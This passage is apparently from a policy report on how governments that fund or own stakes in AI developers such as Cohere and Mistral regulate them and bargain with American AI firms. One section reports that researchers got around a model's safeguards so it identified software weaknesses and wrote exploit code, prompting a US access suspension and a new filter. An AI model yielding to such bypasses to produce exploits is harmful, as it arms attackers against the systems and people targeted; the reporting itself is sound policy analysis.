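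OpenAI also had its own reasons to change. By September 2026 it faced 37 lawsuits in the United States over Tumbler Ridge besides British Columbia's, so preventing another attack was in its financial interest. Many of its new safeguards apply worldwide, which would be a large concession for Canada alone. A government request can still determine which of several possible changes a company makes first.

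Scrutiny also usually comes too late. Canada got a police contact after the shooting, and after the breach Australia got a promise of faster warnings. Neither government gained the right to examine OpenAI's next model before its release. Britain has some of that access and the EU can demand information by law, so a country that wanted to prevent another incident would do better to copy them than to rely on summoning Altman after one.

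The US government has far more influence over these companies than any middle power does. It can apply American law to their headquarters, staff and exports, and in June 2026 one US order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models. British Columbia had to bring its case against OpenAI in a Californian court, where the company could invoke the US Constitution in its defence.

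## Do governments go easier on companies they own or sponsor?

Governments often go easier on companies they own or sponsor, but owning shares is probably not the main reason. American regulators fined public power stations and hospitals less often than private ones for breaking the same air pollution rules. But Germany has also protected carmakers and a payments company in which the federal government held no shares. However, listed companies with state owners have tended to do more for the environment than other companies. A government with a stake as small as Canada's in Cohere risks very little money by regulating strictly, but its ministers could be badly embarrassed.

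### Why a government might hold back

An owner loses money when a rule lowers a company's profits. This is the simplest reason for a government to go easier on a company, but it applies only if the government holds shares in the company or has an outstanding loan to it.

A strict rule that hurts a company can also make ministers' judgement look bad if they have told voters that the company is a national success. This can happen even if the government owns no part of it.

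A government may also depend on the company as a supplier. Regulators can threaten to close an ordinary firm, but as Konisky and Teodoro (2016) point out in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, the US Environmental Protection Agency could hardly threaten to close the Navy. If a ministry runs its daily work on Mistral's models, it will not want a regulator to order them withdrawn.

People who move between governments and companies take contacts and opinions with them. Mistral gained both when it hired a former digital minister. But such moves do not always favour the company. Governments need people who understand AI, and many of those people have worked for a developer. An official who hopes for a job in the industry may also want to be known as competent and tough.

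The economist János Kornai described another problem, the soft budget constraint, in his studies of state firms in socialist Hungary. A firm has a soft budget constraint if its managers expect the state to rescue it with subsidies, cheap loans or tax relief if it keeps losing money. Such managers have less reason to avoid expensive mistakes, including accidents. For example, Cohere would have less to lose from its software leaking a bank's files if it could count on the Canadian government to replace the income from customers who left. It can't at present, because it depends mostly on private investors and Canada's payments depend on milestones.

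Officials who show forbearance know that a stricter rule would be justified. Forbearance can turn into regulatory capture, in which officials come to share the company's view of a problem and no longer believe the stricter rule is justified. State ownership does not prevent this. *State owned enterprises as institutional actors in contemporary capitalism and beyond* argues that the top managers of state-owned companies can pursue their own goals and even shape the rules they work under.

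### What a strict rule would cost Canada

Suppose Canada has paid the full C$1.6 billion for about 4.5 per cent of Cohere and is considering a law that would require outside tests before each release. Also suppose investors expect the law to reduce Cohere's value by a tenth, which is probably too pessimistic for a testing rule.

1. Cohere's value falls by C$3.57 billion, from C$35.7 billion to about C$32.1 billion.
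2. Canada bears 4.5 per cent of that loss, or C$160 million.
3. The other shareholders lose the remaining C$3.4 billion.

Canada's federal government spends more than C$500 billion a year, so it spends C$160 million in less than three hours. If a rule cut Mistral's value by 10%, Bpifrance would lose only about €36 million.

A fine could leave the treasury better off. If a federal regulator fined Cohere C$100 million and the company's value fell by the same amount, Canada's shares would lose C$4.5 million and the government would collect C$100 million.

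The political damage can't be measured exactly, but it could easily be larger than the treasury's loss. BetaKit reported that the finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, has said Canadians should be proud of the Cohere investment and should support a planned C$25 billion sovereign wealth fund in the same way. The fund will buy stakes in Canadian projects and companies. If the government's own rule visibly hurt Cohere, the opposition could use that to attack the fund, which is more than 150 times the size of the treasury's loss.

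Political pressure can also push a minister towards strict rules, because voters would blame a government that had gone easy on Cohere before a serious accident. But a strict rule draws complaints immediately, while the accident may never happen or may happen under another government. Pride in the company is therefore likely to influence ministers more than the value of the shares, and on balance it makes them more lenient.

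The Canada Development Investment Corporation is buying the shares. Its managers may care more about the C$160 million than the finance minister does, because their job is to look after the government's assets. They can warn ministers about the effect of a rule, but they don't write the law.

If money were the main motive, governments would be most lenient towards companies they held large stakes in, and would not protect companies they did not own. If pride and dependence mattered more, they would protect some companies they held no shares in.

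### Public power stations, hospitals and waterworks

Konisky and Teodoro compared government-owned and private American facilities that did similar work. For air pollution, they followed 3,102 power stations and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11 per cent of the power stations and 18 per cent of the hospitals. For drinking water, they studied 4,277 utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 89 per cent of these. They controlled for earlier violations, local poverty and unemployment, and several other differences.

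| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking air pollution rules | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious or persistent air violations | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Unsafe or wrongly treated water | 14% more violations | Yes |
| Failure to test water or report results | 29% more violations | Yes |
| Any punishment for an air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
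| A fine for an air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action over a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The evidence that public facilities broke the rules more often is stronger than the evidence that regulators treated them leniently. Only one of the three enforcement results is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro still count the water result as support because their data covered almost every large utility, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. When they widened the air pollution comparison to every type of large facility, public ones still broke the rules slightly more often, but the difference was no longer significant.

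The largest difference in water violations, 29 per cent, was in failures to test or report. Managers have more control over these than over the quality of a river. Most AI safety rules also require testing and reporting, so a similar weakness in a state-backed developer would matter.

But the explanation for the violations does not fit Mistral or Cohere well. A public waterworks often needs political approval to raise its prices, so it may struggle to pay for new equipment. An AI company can raise prices or ask investors for money, and it can lose customers to a competitor if it gets a bad reputation.

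The explanation for the leniency applies better to AI companies. Fining a public utility takes money from the people the regulator is trying to protect, and closing it may leave them without water. A regulator would face a similar problem if public services relied on one AI company. Federal and state officials enforced the laws, while local governments owned most of the public facilities, so the regulators usually had no shares or revenue of their own to protect. This suggests governments can be lenient without a financial interest.

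Public bodies may also get politicians to change the rules. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, resisted environmental laws that threatened its Tellico Dam. It lost in court, but Congress later exempted the dam. A national AI company with allies in parliament could try the same, even if the regulator enforced the rules.

### German carmakers and Volkswagen's state shareholder

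In June 2013 EU negotiators agreed that new cars should emit on average no more than 95 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2020. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government delayed the vote and got a softer deal that November. The new deal let manufacturers leave the most polluting 5 per cent of their cars out of the calculation in 2020 and gave them extra credit for electric cars.

Public ownership of Volkswagen is a poor explanation for what Merkel did. The German state of Lower Saxony owns about 12 per cent of the company's shares and holds 20 per cent of the votes, enough to block major decisions, and it has two seats on the supervisory board. But the federal government negotiated in Brussels, and it owned no Volkswagen shares. BMW and Daimler, which sold larger cars, had more to gain from a delay, and no German government owned part of either. Volkswagen had already promised in March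 2013 to reach 95 grams by 2020.

Jobs explain the policy better, since the German car industry employed about 750,000 people. BetaKit put Cohere's workforce at just over 800 in October 2026, so Canada would have a much weaker economic reason to protect it. Ministers would mainly be protecting their hopes for the company and their own reputations.

Lower Saxony's ownership did matter in another way, because it let Volkswagen read a head of government's speech in advance, which few companies under investigation get to do. In October 2015, weeks after American regulators exposed Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests, the state's premier, Stephan Weil, who sat on the company's board, sent it a draft of a speech he was about to give on the scandal. Weil later said that he had wanted Volkswagen to check the facts and that his criticism had stayed in the speech.

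The state did not shield Volkswagen from punishment, though. In 2018 prosecutors in Braunschweig, in Lower Saxony, fined the company €1 billion, which went to the state's budget. As a shareholder, Lower Saxony bore only about €120 million of the cost. The calculation is the same as in the Cohere example, although the prosecutors did not need a financial reason to act.

Canada is unlikely to have as much influence over Cohere as Lower Saxony has over Volkswagen, because its stake is smaller and it has announced no board seat. But the advance copy of the speech is a relevant warning, because a minister who regularly speaks to a company's managers can easily start checking criticism with them before making it public.

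### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, is a closer parallel to Mistral and Cohere because it was a technology company that many Germans were proud of. The German state owned no shares in it, though a state-owned bank had lent it €100 million.

In early 2019 the Financial Times reported evidence of fraud at Wirecard, and the share price fell. BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, banned new bets against the shares for two months. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists, suspecting them of market manipulation. That September, Chancellor Angela Merkel promoted Wirecard's plans during a visit to China. The company collapsed in June 2020, after admitting that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold probably did not exist.

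BaFin had treated Wirecard as the victim of its critics. National pride may have contributed to that mistake, but it was not the only cause. BaFin directly supervised only Wirecard's bank, not the whole group, and the company's auditors had approved its accounts for years. The EU's financial markets authority later found that BaFin's frequent, detailed reports to the finance ministry put its independence at risk, and that BaFin did not know enough about which of its employees owned Wirecard shares.

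Governments could make a similar mistake with AI. If an American laboratory published evidence of a dangerous flaw in a Mistral model, French officials might suspect a commercial attack, especially as Mistral already accuses its American rivals of spreading fear for their own benefit. Even if the officials were right about the laboratory's motive, the flaw could still be real. But anyone can test an open-weight model, unlike Wirecard's accounts, so officials could quickly find out whether the flaw existed.

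### Owners that set higher standards

Other research supports the idea that state ownership can improve a company's behaviour. *Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement* (Hsu, Liang and Matos, 2017) found that listed companies with state owners did more about environmental problems than other listed companies. The published version covered 44 countries from 2004 to 2017. The difference was larger where environmental regulation was weak, which suggests that governments sometimes use ownership as a substitute for law.

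The 2017 version also found that state-owned companies improved their environmental performance more than other companies did after the Copenhagen Accord, a 2009 climate agreement. This is better evidence than a simple comparison because it shows a change after governments made a public commitment.

These findings conflict with the American ones less than they seem to. Konisky and Teodoro counted violations of specific laws, mostly at local public services with no private shareholders. Hsu and colleagues studied the broader environmental efforts of listed companies. A company could invest heavily in clean energy and still break a pollution limit.

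Cohere has private investors, so it looks more like the companies in the second study. But the benefit was greater when the domestic government owned more, so a 4.5 per cent stake may have little effect. The 2017 version also found that the benefit came from shares that governments held directly, not from those held by sovereign wealth funds. Canada's stake may work more like a fund's, because Canada bought it through a state-owned company on commercial terms. State-owned companies also did not have better corporate governance, which determines who can stop a risky release.

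The effect was also stronger in countries with insecure energy supplies, where governments had a practical reason, besides any concern for the environment, to want companies to use energy differently. A government that uses Cohere's software has a similar reason to want it secure against theft, but it gains less directly from testing it for biological weapons risks. State ownership is therefore more likely to improve security than to reduce the most extreme risks.

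Research on China shows that which officials are in charge also matters. *Government's green grip* found that companies controlled by intermediate levels of government had better environmental records than those controlled by the most central or most local levels. Liang and Langbein found that provinces where state-owned companies were more dominant emitted less sulphur dioxide, but the effect was significant only where there were few corruption investigations. The reason is unclear, because few investigations could mean either little corruption or little effort to find it. The Chinese companies are under much firmer state control than Mistral or Cohere, so these results are a weak guide to the effects of small government stakes.

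From 2008, Sweden required its state-owned companies to publish sustainability reports under an international standard, years before EU law required anything similar from large private companies. These reports can't guarantee good behaviour, but outsiders can check them. Sweden could set the requirement itself because it owned most of these companies outright or held large stakes in them. France would have had to persuade Mistral's managers or other shareholders that the company should publish a safety framework.

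### South Korea funds AI developers and regulates them

South Korea sponsors several AI companies and has a general AI law. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, including LG, SK Telecom and Naver, to build national AI models with public support. The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, previously led AI research at LG, as The News International's *South Korea passes world’s first comprehensive AI law, reshaping global regulation* noted. This gives him close ties to a company that his ministry both funds and regulates, though it does not show that he favoured LG.

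Parliament had passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, before the government chose the teams, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. According to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, its duties cover

- "high-impact" AI, meaning fully automated systems in sectors such as energy, transport and finance;
- safety obligations for the most powerful models, based partly on how much computing went into training them;
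- labels or hidden markings for AI-generated content.

In January 2026, the government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, yet met the criteria for the safety obligations, and it did not think any Korean service counted as high-impact AI. The duty to label content was therefore the part of the law most likely to affect companies immediately.

Enforcement is light too. For at least a year, the ministry will not investigate or penalise companies, and it may extend this period. After that, it can fine a company only for ignoring an order to correct a violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about US$20,000. The EU's maximum fine for model developers is at least €15 million, several hundred times as much.

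This looks like leniency towards the whole industry rather than towards the companies Korea funds. Foreign developers get the same low fines and grace period as Korean ones, and the largest have an extra duty to appoint a representative in Korea. OpenAI and Google met the criteria for this duty, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026). Korean start-ups also complained about the law, and a representative of the start-ups asked why they had to go first.

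The law was meant to promote AI as well as control it. *Could you be fined for AI content?* (Cho, 2026) explains that the law gives the government a legal basis for funding AI research, start-ups and data centres. The Korea Herald reported that the ministry considered growth the law's main purpose. The first changes to the law also helped the industry. From 21 July 2026, before any company could be fined, an amendment had public bodies consider AI products and services first when buying, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

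A policy official at Amazon's cloud business said that giving guidance before enforcing South Korea's AI Basic Act was the right order, according to 심 (2026) in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*. Amazon sells AI services and so has an interest in late enforcement, but the argument is reasonable for a new law whose terms are still unclear. In November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won said that companies did not know which duties applied to them and that victims lacked adequate remedies if an AI agent caused an accident, according to 김 (2026) in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*.

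Korea may add more rules. Its national AI strategy committee decided in November to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). The committee also plans a separate law for defence and national security, which the Basic Act does not cover.

A government can fund national developers and still keep a law that binds them, as Korea does. It is too early to know whether the ministry would enforce that law as readily against LG as against Google, because it can't impose penalties before January 2027.

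### Separating the owner from the regulator

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, advises governments to keep a "clear separation" between their role as owners of companies and their other roles, particularly regulation (*Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises*, 2015, revised 2024). It also says that states should not exempt their companies from laws or enforcement. One reason is that a regulator who acts against a state-controlled company may come into conflict with other parts of the government.

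The guidelines are not binding and probably do not cover Mistral or Cohere. They apply to companies that a state controls, usually through a majority of the votes. A minority stake counts only if something else, such as a shareholders' agreement, gives the state effective control. A golden share may count, depending on the powers it gives the state.

Governments could still apply the principle to smaller stakes. France already comes close, because Bpifrance holds the shares in Mistral while the European Commission enforces the rules on its models. In Korea, by contrast, the same ministry promotes AI and enforces the law. Canada is in between, because a state-owned company will hold the Cohere shares but the industry department both funds Cohere and leads the AI Safety Institute.

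Separation limits how far a government can use its shares to improve safety. Under the guidelines, governments should not intervene in a company's management, which would rule out ordering it to delay a model. An owner may still set broad expectations, including how much risk the company may take. A government could therefore expect Cohere to publish limits for dangerous abilities without deciding on each release, though a small shareholder could not enforce that expectation with its votes alone.

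Separating ownership from regulation also does little about political pride, which is probably the stronger motive for leniency. Even if Canada moved its Cohere shares to an independent fund, Evan Solomon, the AI minister, would still be promoting the company in public while preparing the laws that apply to it.

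## Does having its own AI company strengthen a country's hand with the American ones?

Having its own AI company mostly helps a country refuse American demands, because the country loses less if an American developer or the US government cuts off access. It does less to help the country demand safety measures from an American developer, which loses no more than before if it has to leave the country's market. How much the company helps depends on how good its model is and whether it can keep buying American chips. When Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models in June 2026, having a domestic AI company did not visibly help France or Canada regain access sooner.

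### The case for a domestic company

On 3 December 2026, President Emmanuel Macron told Adopt AI, a business conference in Paris, that Europeans had to decide to be part of AI's future if they did not want to be "consumers of American or Chinese solutions", according to Alliancy's *Emmanuel Macron presse les entreprises d'adopter l'IA… sans cesser d'embaucher des juniors* (2026). He added that, apart from the United States and China, Canada and France were "the only two in the world to have a competitive frontier model", a quotation that comes from Townhall (2026), a conservative American site that used it to mock him. His claim is generous, since the best American models scored well above anything from Mistral or Cohere in October, and South Korea is paying five teams to build models of its own.

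Supporters of national AI companies mainly want a fallback. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told a conference in California in November that countries need domestic models to protect their security, privacy and commercial interests, according to HeadTopics' *Mistral AI CEO Defies Political Ties Amidst French Election*. Evan Solomon similarly said the Cohere stake would help Canada "control and build this technology".

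A domestic developer also keeps experts in the country. The government can hire them or ask them what a foreign model can do. France's AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, argued that giving up research on frontier models would leave the country without a defence against cyberattacks, according to Clubic's *Scandalisé par les restrictions des modèles Fable 5 et Mythos 5*. But Britain has gained this kind of expertise without a developer comparable to Mistral. Its AI Security Institute helped test the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 before release.

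The last argument is that having a national AI company gives a country something to offer in talks on international rules. Macron wants a coalition of "independent and democratic nations" that includes Europe, Canada, Brazil, Singapore and Australia, according to Alliancy's *Au salon Adopt AI, l'Europe prêche la souveraineté*. In such talks, France could offer to restrain Mistral if other countries restrained their developers, while a country with no developer could only ask them to. But a country with its own AI company also has a reason to resist limits, as France did over the AI Act in 2023. A country can also have influence without one, as Britain did when it hosted the first AI safety summit that year.

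### The American order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order also covered the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched them off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

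The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but other researchers can check its claim by testing the same models.

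| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US government orders the suspension |
| 26 June | It lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | It lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The controls lasted 18 days. About 100 American organisations regained access to Mythos first, according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June, Anthropic was still talking to the government about access for its foreign partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

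Alliancy's *Le kill switch sur Fable 5 et Mythos 5* (2026) pointed out that the order did not distinguish allies from adversaries. France and Canada therefore lost access along with everyone else. All countries then regained access to Fable at the same time, whether or not they had a national AI company. French and Canadian officials may have lobbied Washington in private, but Anthropic's account of the settlement mentions only the US government and other American companies.

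Washington also got safety measures out of the episode. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also promised the government expanded early access to its most capable future models, with staff and computing power for testing them. Some of this was not new, because Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years. Still, Canada has not announced any promise of early access from Cohere, nor has France from Mistral.

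### How Ottawa, Paris and Brussels responded

Prime Minister Mark Carney responded on 14 June, during a visit to Ireland. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Canada's Mark Carney says U.S. AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence* (2026). He did not blame Washington and said nobody had done anything wrong. According to Erkul Dayanc's *Canadian premier warns AI export ban shows risks of reliance* (2026), Carney compared the danger of relying on one option to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks depended heavily on one another, and called for "redundancy and diversity" in AI.

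Macron was more critical. At the end of the G7 summit on 17 June, he welcomed Washington's recognition that these models could be dangerous but called its reaction "strictly nationalist". He wanted better regulation to keep the most advanced models away from authoritarian regimes, according to Boursorama's *Du G7 à VivaTech, la souveraineté numérique au coeur des débats*. The same day, the French economy ministry launched an initiative to persuade large public and private buyers, including some in Germany, Spain and Belgium, to choose European suppliers.

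A European Commission spokesman said the order strengthened the case for technological sovereignty. The Commission was also examining what the cut-off meant for European users, according to Omni's *Kanada efter AI-stoppet*. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was more conciliatory, saying the United States and the EU had to be strong partners in AI.

These reactions were mostly about supply. Macron also raised regulation, but in their reported statements none of the three asked for early access to test Anthropic's next models, which Washington obtained.

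### A bargaining example

Having its own AI company helps a country refuse demands more than it helps the country make them. Suppose, for illustration, that an American model is worth 100 to a country and a domestic model that does the same jobs is worth 60. If the country lost the American model, it would be worse off by 100 without the domestic model, but by only 40 with it.

Now suppose Washington threatens to cut off the American model unless the country drops its tax on technology companies, which is worth 70. A country without a domestic model should drop the tax, because losing 70 is better than losing 100. A country with one should keep the tax and accept the loss of 40.

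A demand for safety works differently. Suppose the country wants outsiders to test the American model because it expects an untested version to cause damage of 50. The developer, which earns a profit of 30 in the country, refuses. The country can then either accept the untested model, which is still worth 50 to it after the damage, or ban it.

- Without a domestic model, a ban would leave the country with nothing, so its threat is a bluff.
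- With a domestic model, a ban would leave it with 60, so it would be better off carrying out the threat.

In both cases, the developer would spend at most 30 on the test, because that is all it would lose by leaving. The domestic model can make the country's threat believable, but it cannot increase that loss. If the domestic company took customers from the American developer, the developer's profit might fall to 20, and it would leave if the test cost more than that.

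| | No domestic model | Domestic model worth 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the country of losing the American model | 100 | 40 |
| Would it drop a tax worth 70 to keep access? | Yes | No |
| Would it ban an untested model that does damage of 50? | No | Yes |
| Most the developer would spend on tests to stay | 30 | 30 |

The example assumes that the domestic model is safe. If that model also did damage worth 20, banning the American model would leave the country with 40. The country would then be better off accepting the untested American model, so its threat would again be a bluff. A government that wants to use Mistral as leverage over OpenAI's safety therefore has a reason to have Mistral's models tested first.

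In June, Anthropic wanted to keep selling abroad and the US government stopped it. Threatening to ban Anthropic's products would have put little pressure on Washington, because the company would have borne most of the financial loss. France and Canada can threaten to restrict a developer's access to their markets if it resists a test, but they need other ways to influence the American government.

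### How good is the fallback?

The figure of 60 is too high for some jobs and too low for others. A Mistral or Cohere model may draft letters or summarise files almost as well as an American one. It would be a much poorer substitute for Mythos, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software weaknesses better than any other model. If the domestic model were worth only 10 for that job, losing Mythos would still leave the country 90 worse off.

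Both champions' home governments have acknowledged this gap in some way. *Why Being Locked Out of Frontier AI is The Sovereignty Threat* (Geist, 2026) reports that Canada's cyber defence agency had access to Anthropic's most advanced model before the shutdown, and that Solomon called that access essential for protecting Canadian institutions. Mensch said in November that Mistral lagged behind its American and Chinese competitors.

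In June, customers could switch to an older Anthropic model or to one from OpenAI, so they did not need a national AI company as a fallback. Such a company would be much more valuable if the US government cut off all American models at once, but that is less likely because it would hurt American companies more.

Stronger Chinese open-weight models also make a national champion less valuable as a fallback. A country can download one and run it on its own computers, where nobody else can switch it off. If the Chinese model were worth 55, the domestic model worth 60 would add only 5. For a defence ministry that refuses to use Chinese software, the domestic model would still add the full 60. Geist considers reliance on Chinese AI a "non-starter", but a hospital or a small company may be less strict.

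Mistral and Cohere also depend on American suppliers. On 3 December Macron said it was very hard to make progress without Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. The US government has restricted sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China, and President Donald Trump threatened in August 2025 to restrict exports of American technology and chips to the EU, according to Journal du Net's *L'Europe s'inquiète après la désactivation de Mythos 5 et Fable 5*.

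A chip ban would make the next model much harder to train, though a French ministry could keep using a model it already ran on its own machines. If the domestic model's value fell from 60 to 30 as American models improved, the country's loss from going without the American ones would rise from 40 to 70. The country in the example would then be almost indifferent between keeping the tax and dropping it. AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports that after the June order, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, addressed this part of the problem by pointing to a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips.

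American investors are a smaller weakness. Nvidia owns shares in both Mistral and Cohere, but it has more power over them as their chip supplier.

### The risk of relying on one company

France's economy minister, Roland Lescure, accepts the case for European AI but doubts that one company can provide it. During a visit to San Francisco, he said Europe had to develop "a whole ecosystem", according to the Bulgarian newspaper Standart. He said Mistral might keep developing frontier models or become an efficient, profitable services company. Asked whether he had recommended the first, he replied that companies "do what they can and what they want".

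If Mistral stopped training frontier models, France would lose much of its fallback, and the minister did not claim he could prevent that. By December he was calling Mistral a European champion and saying that Europe needed frontier AI. This is consistent with his warning, since he can support Mistral and still want an alternative to it.

The European Commission is already paying for the EUROPA consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters that works in all 24 official EU languages. The consortium will train the model on the EU's public supercomputers.

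A second European developer could help with safety as well as supply. If EUROPA's model is good enough, France could more credibly threaten to take its contracts away from Mistral over a failed security test. But if governments chose between the two mainly on price or speed, each would have a reason to test less.

### More developers and open weights

Competition could make the whole industry less careful. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, each able to go faster by skimping on safety. They found that adding teams can increase the danger, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill.

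The model fits Mistral and Cohere poorly for now, because OpenAI is unlikely to cut a test short over a competitor far behind it. It would fit better if Macron succeeded in getting Mistral to raise more money and "stay in the game". Carney's comparison with 2008 supports the opposite view. If every bank used the same American AI model, one flaw could affect them all, and a second AI model would limit the damage.

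Open weights create a more direct conflict between sovereignty and safety. In June Macron called for support for open-source technology (Lellouche, 2026, *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source*). An open-weight model is an excellent fallback because nobody can withdraw it after release, but this also means that nobody can take it away from a criminal.

The conflict is sharpest for very capable models. If Mistral published the weights of a model as good as Mythos at finding software weaknesses, French hospitals could use it to repair their systems whatever Washington decided, but attackers could use it too. Giving the weights only to approved public bodies and allied governments would be a safer compromise. They would still have a model that Washington could not switch off, although the risk of theft would grow with every copy.

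### Access deals, pooling and international limits

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, thinks Canada should seek guaranteed access to American models in trade talks. He argues that Canada will not outspend or outbuild the American companies, and that many organisations cannot rely on open models alone. The United States has declined to renew its trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, which could lead to years of negotiations. Geist wants Canada to use those talks to demand that Canadian companies face the same security requirements as American ones, with no exclusion based on nationality. If Canada cannot get that, he wants it to get access before other allies.

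In the bargaining example, such a deal would preserve all 100, whereas a national champion would preserve 60. But trade agreements usually let governments make exceptions for national security, which was Washington's reason for the June order. Canada would also be competing with France and Britain for priority access, though the three might get more by negotiating together. Geist's proposal is about access, so it would not by itself make any model safer.

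Others want to pool European resources. On 2 December eight companies, including Mistral, ASML, Airbus and Siemens, agreed at a summit in Paris to cooperate on AI. Mistral and ASML will develop computing capacity, and the Commission is planning a fund that could buy stakes in AI and chip companies, according to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026). This approach keeps a champion but supports it with several countries' resources. The announced projects are industrial.

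Countries would do more for safety by pooling their markets. If ten countries like the one in the example demanded the same test, the developer would lose 300 by leaving, so it would accept a test ten times as expensive. No domestic model could increase the developer's loss from leaving. Under the AI Act, a developer that refuses to comply already risks losing access to 27 countries.

International limits would go further by restricting what any developer may build or release. After the June order, Jean-Luc Mélenchon's left-wing party, La France insoumise, called for United Nations negotiations to regulate AI. It also wanted to fund digital infrastructure with French savings, so it treated limits and domestic capacity as compatible. Middle powers could not make limits work without the United States and China, and a national AI company would still be useful if the talks failed.

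Having a national AI company could also influence which limits a government supports. A ban on models far more capable than today's would restrict the leading American companies first and give Mistral time to catch up, so France would lose little by supporting one. Strict rules on publishing weights would be much harder for France to accept, because publishing weights is one of Mistral's main selling points.

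## What terms would make public support buy safety?

Public support is most likely to improve safety if each payment depends on something an outsider can check, such as whether testers received a model six weeks before its release, and if someone other than the sponsoring minister does the checking. Governments have mostly used conditions like these to protect jobs, factories and domestic ownership, but several of their methods would also work with AI developers.

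Conditionality means the terms a company must meet to receive or keep public support. In *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities*, Mazzucato and Rodrik (2023) count only terms that change a company's behaviour in ways the money does not directly reward. For example, a government that subsidises exports sets a condition if it also requires exporters to train more workers, but not if the subsidy simply leads them to export more. By this standard, Cohere's promise to spend C$1.7 billion on computing in Canada is barely a condition, while requiring six weeks of outside testing would be one.

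The two economists compare conditions by what behaviour they target, whether they are fixed or negotiable, how the government and the company share risks and rewards, and how compliance is measured. The table applies these criteria to five instruments that France or Canada could use.

| Instrument | What it could require | Fixed or negotiated | What the company could lose | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
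| Staged payments | Tests before release, published limits for dangerous abilities | Fixed at signing | Later instalments | Safety institute or outside reviewer |
| Contract clauses | Security tests, fast incident reports | Negotiated for each contract | The contract | The department that uses the software |
| Board seat or observer | Early news of releases and test results | Negotiated | Little | The director or observer |
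| Golden share | Consent before named events | Fixed in the company's articles | The freedom to go ahead | The government, then the courts |
| Public computing time | Risk checks before and during training | Fixed for all users | Access to the machines | The operator of the computers |

### Payments in stages

Italy paid regional subsidies in instalments between 1996 and 2007 to make sure companies carried out their projects. Scotland's offshore wind programme, ScotWind, made companies state how much they would spend on their supply chains, but a company had to spend only 25 per cent of its final commitment to qualify for its lease.

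The German public bank KfW offers a better model. It lent money for energy-efficient buildings and cancelled part of the debt after experts certified that a building met the standard. In 2020 it cancelled 40 per cent of the loan for a refurbishment in the best efficiency class. Cohere may have to repay part of the C$240 million it received earlier, and the Canadian government could similarly offer to cancel some of that debt each time Cohere completed an agreed safety test.

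Staged payments fail if nobody can check whether the company has met the condition, and nobody could check a promise like Cohere's to "keep working" with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Venugopalan, reviewing Mazzucato and Rodrik's cases, concludes that conditions work when they are clear, officials can monitor them and governments enforce them. The Italian scheme paid in instalments but still suffered from political favouritism and, in some cases, organised crime.

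A government can also drop the conditions later. In November 2024 the American chipmaker Intel signed a grant agreement that made public money depend on project milestones, profit-sharing and workforce policies. In August 2025 the US government agreed to pay Intel US$8.9 billion for up to 433 million shares, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors. Five days later the two sides removed the milestones, the profit-sharing and any workforce requirements that went beyond the law, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the closing of the deal. Limits on share buybacks and on some foreign expansion stayed. The exchange may have been fair to taxpayers, who got shares for money the government had planned to give away, but the government gave up most of its conditions when it became a shareholder.

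### Contracts and computing time

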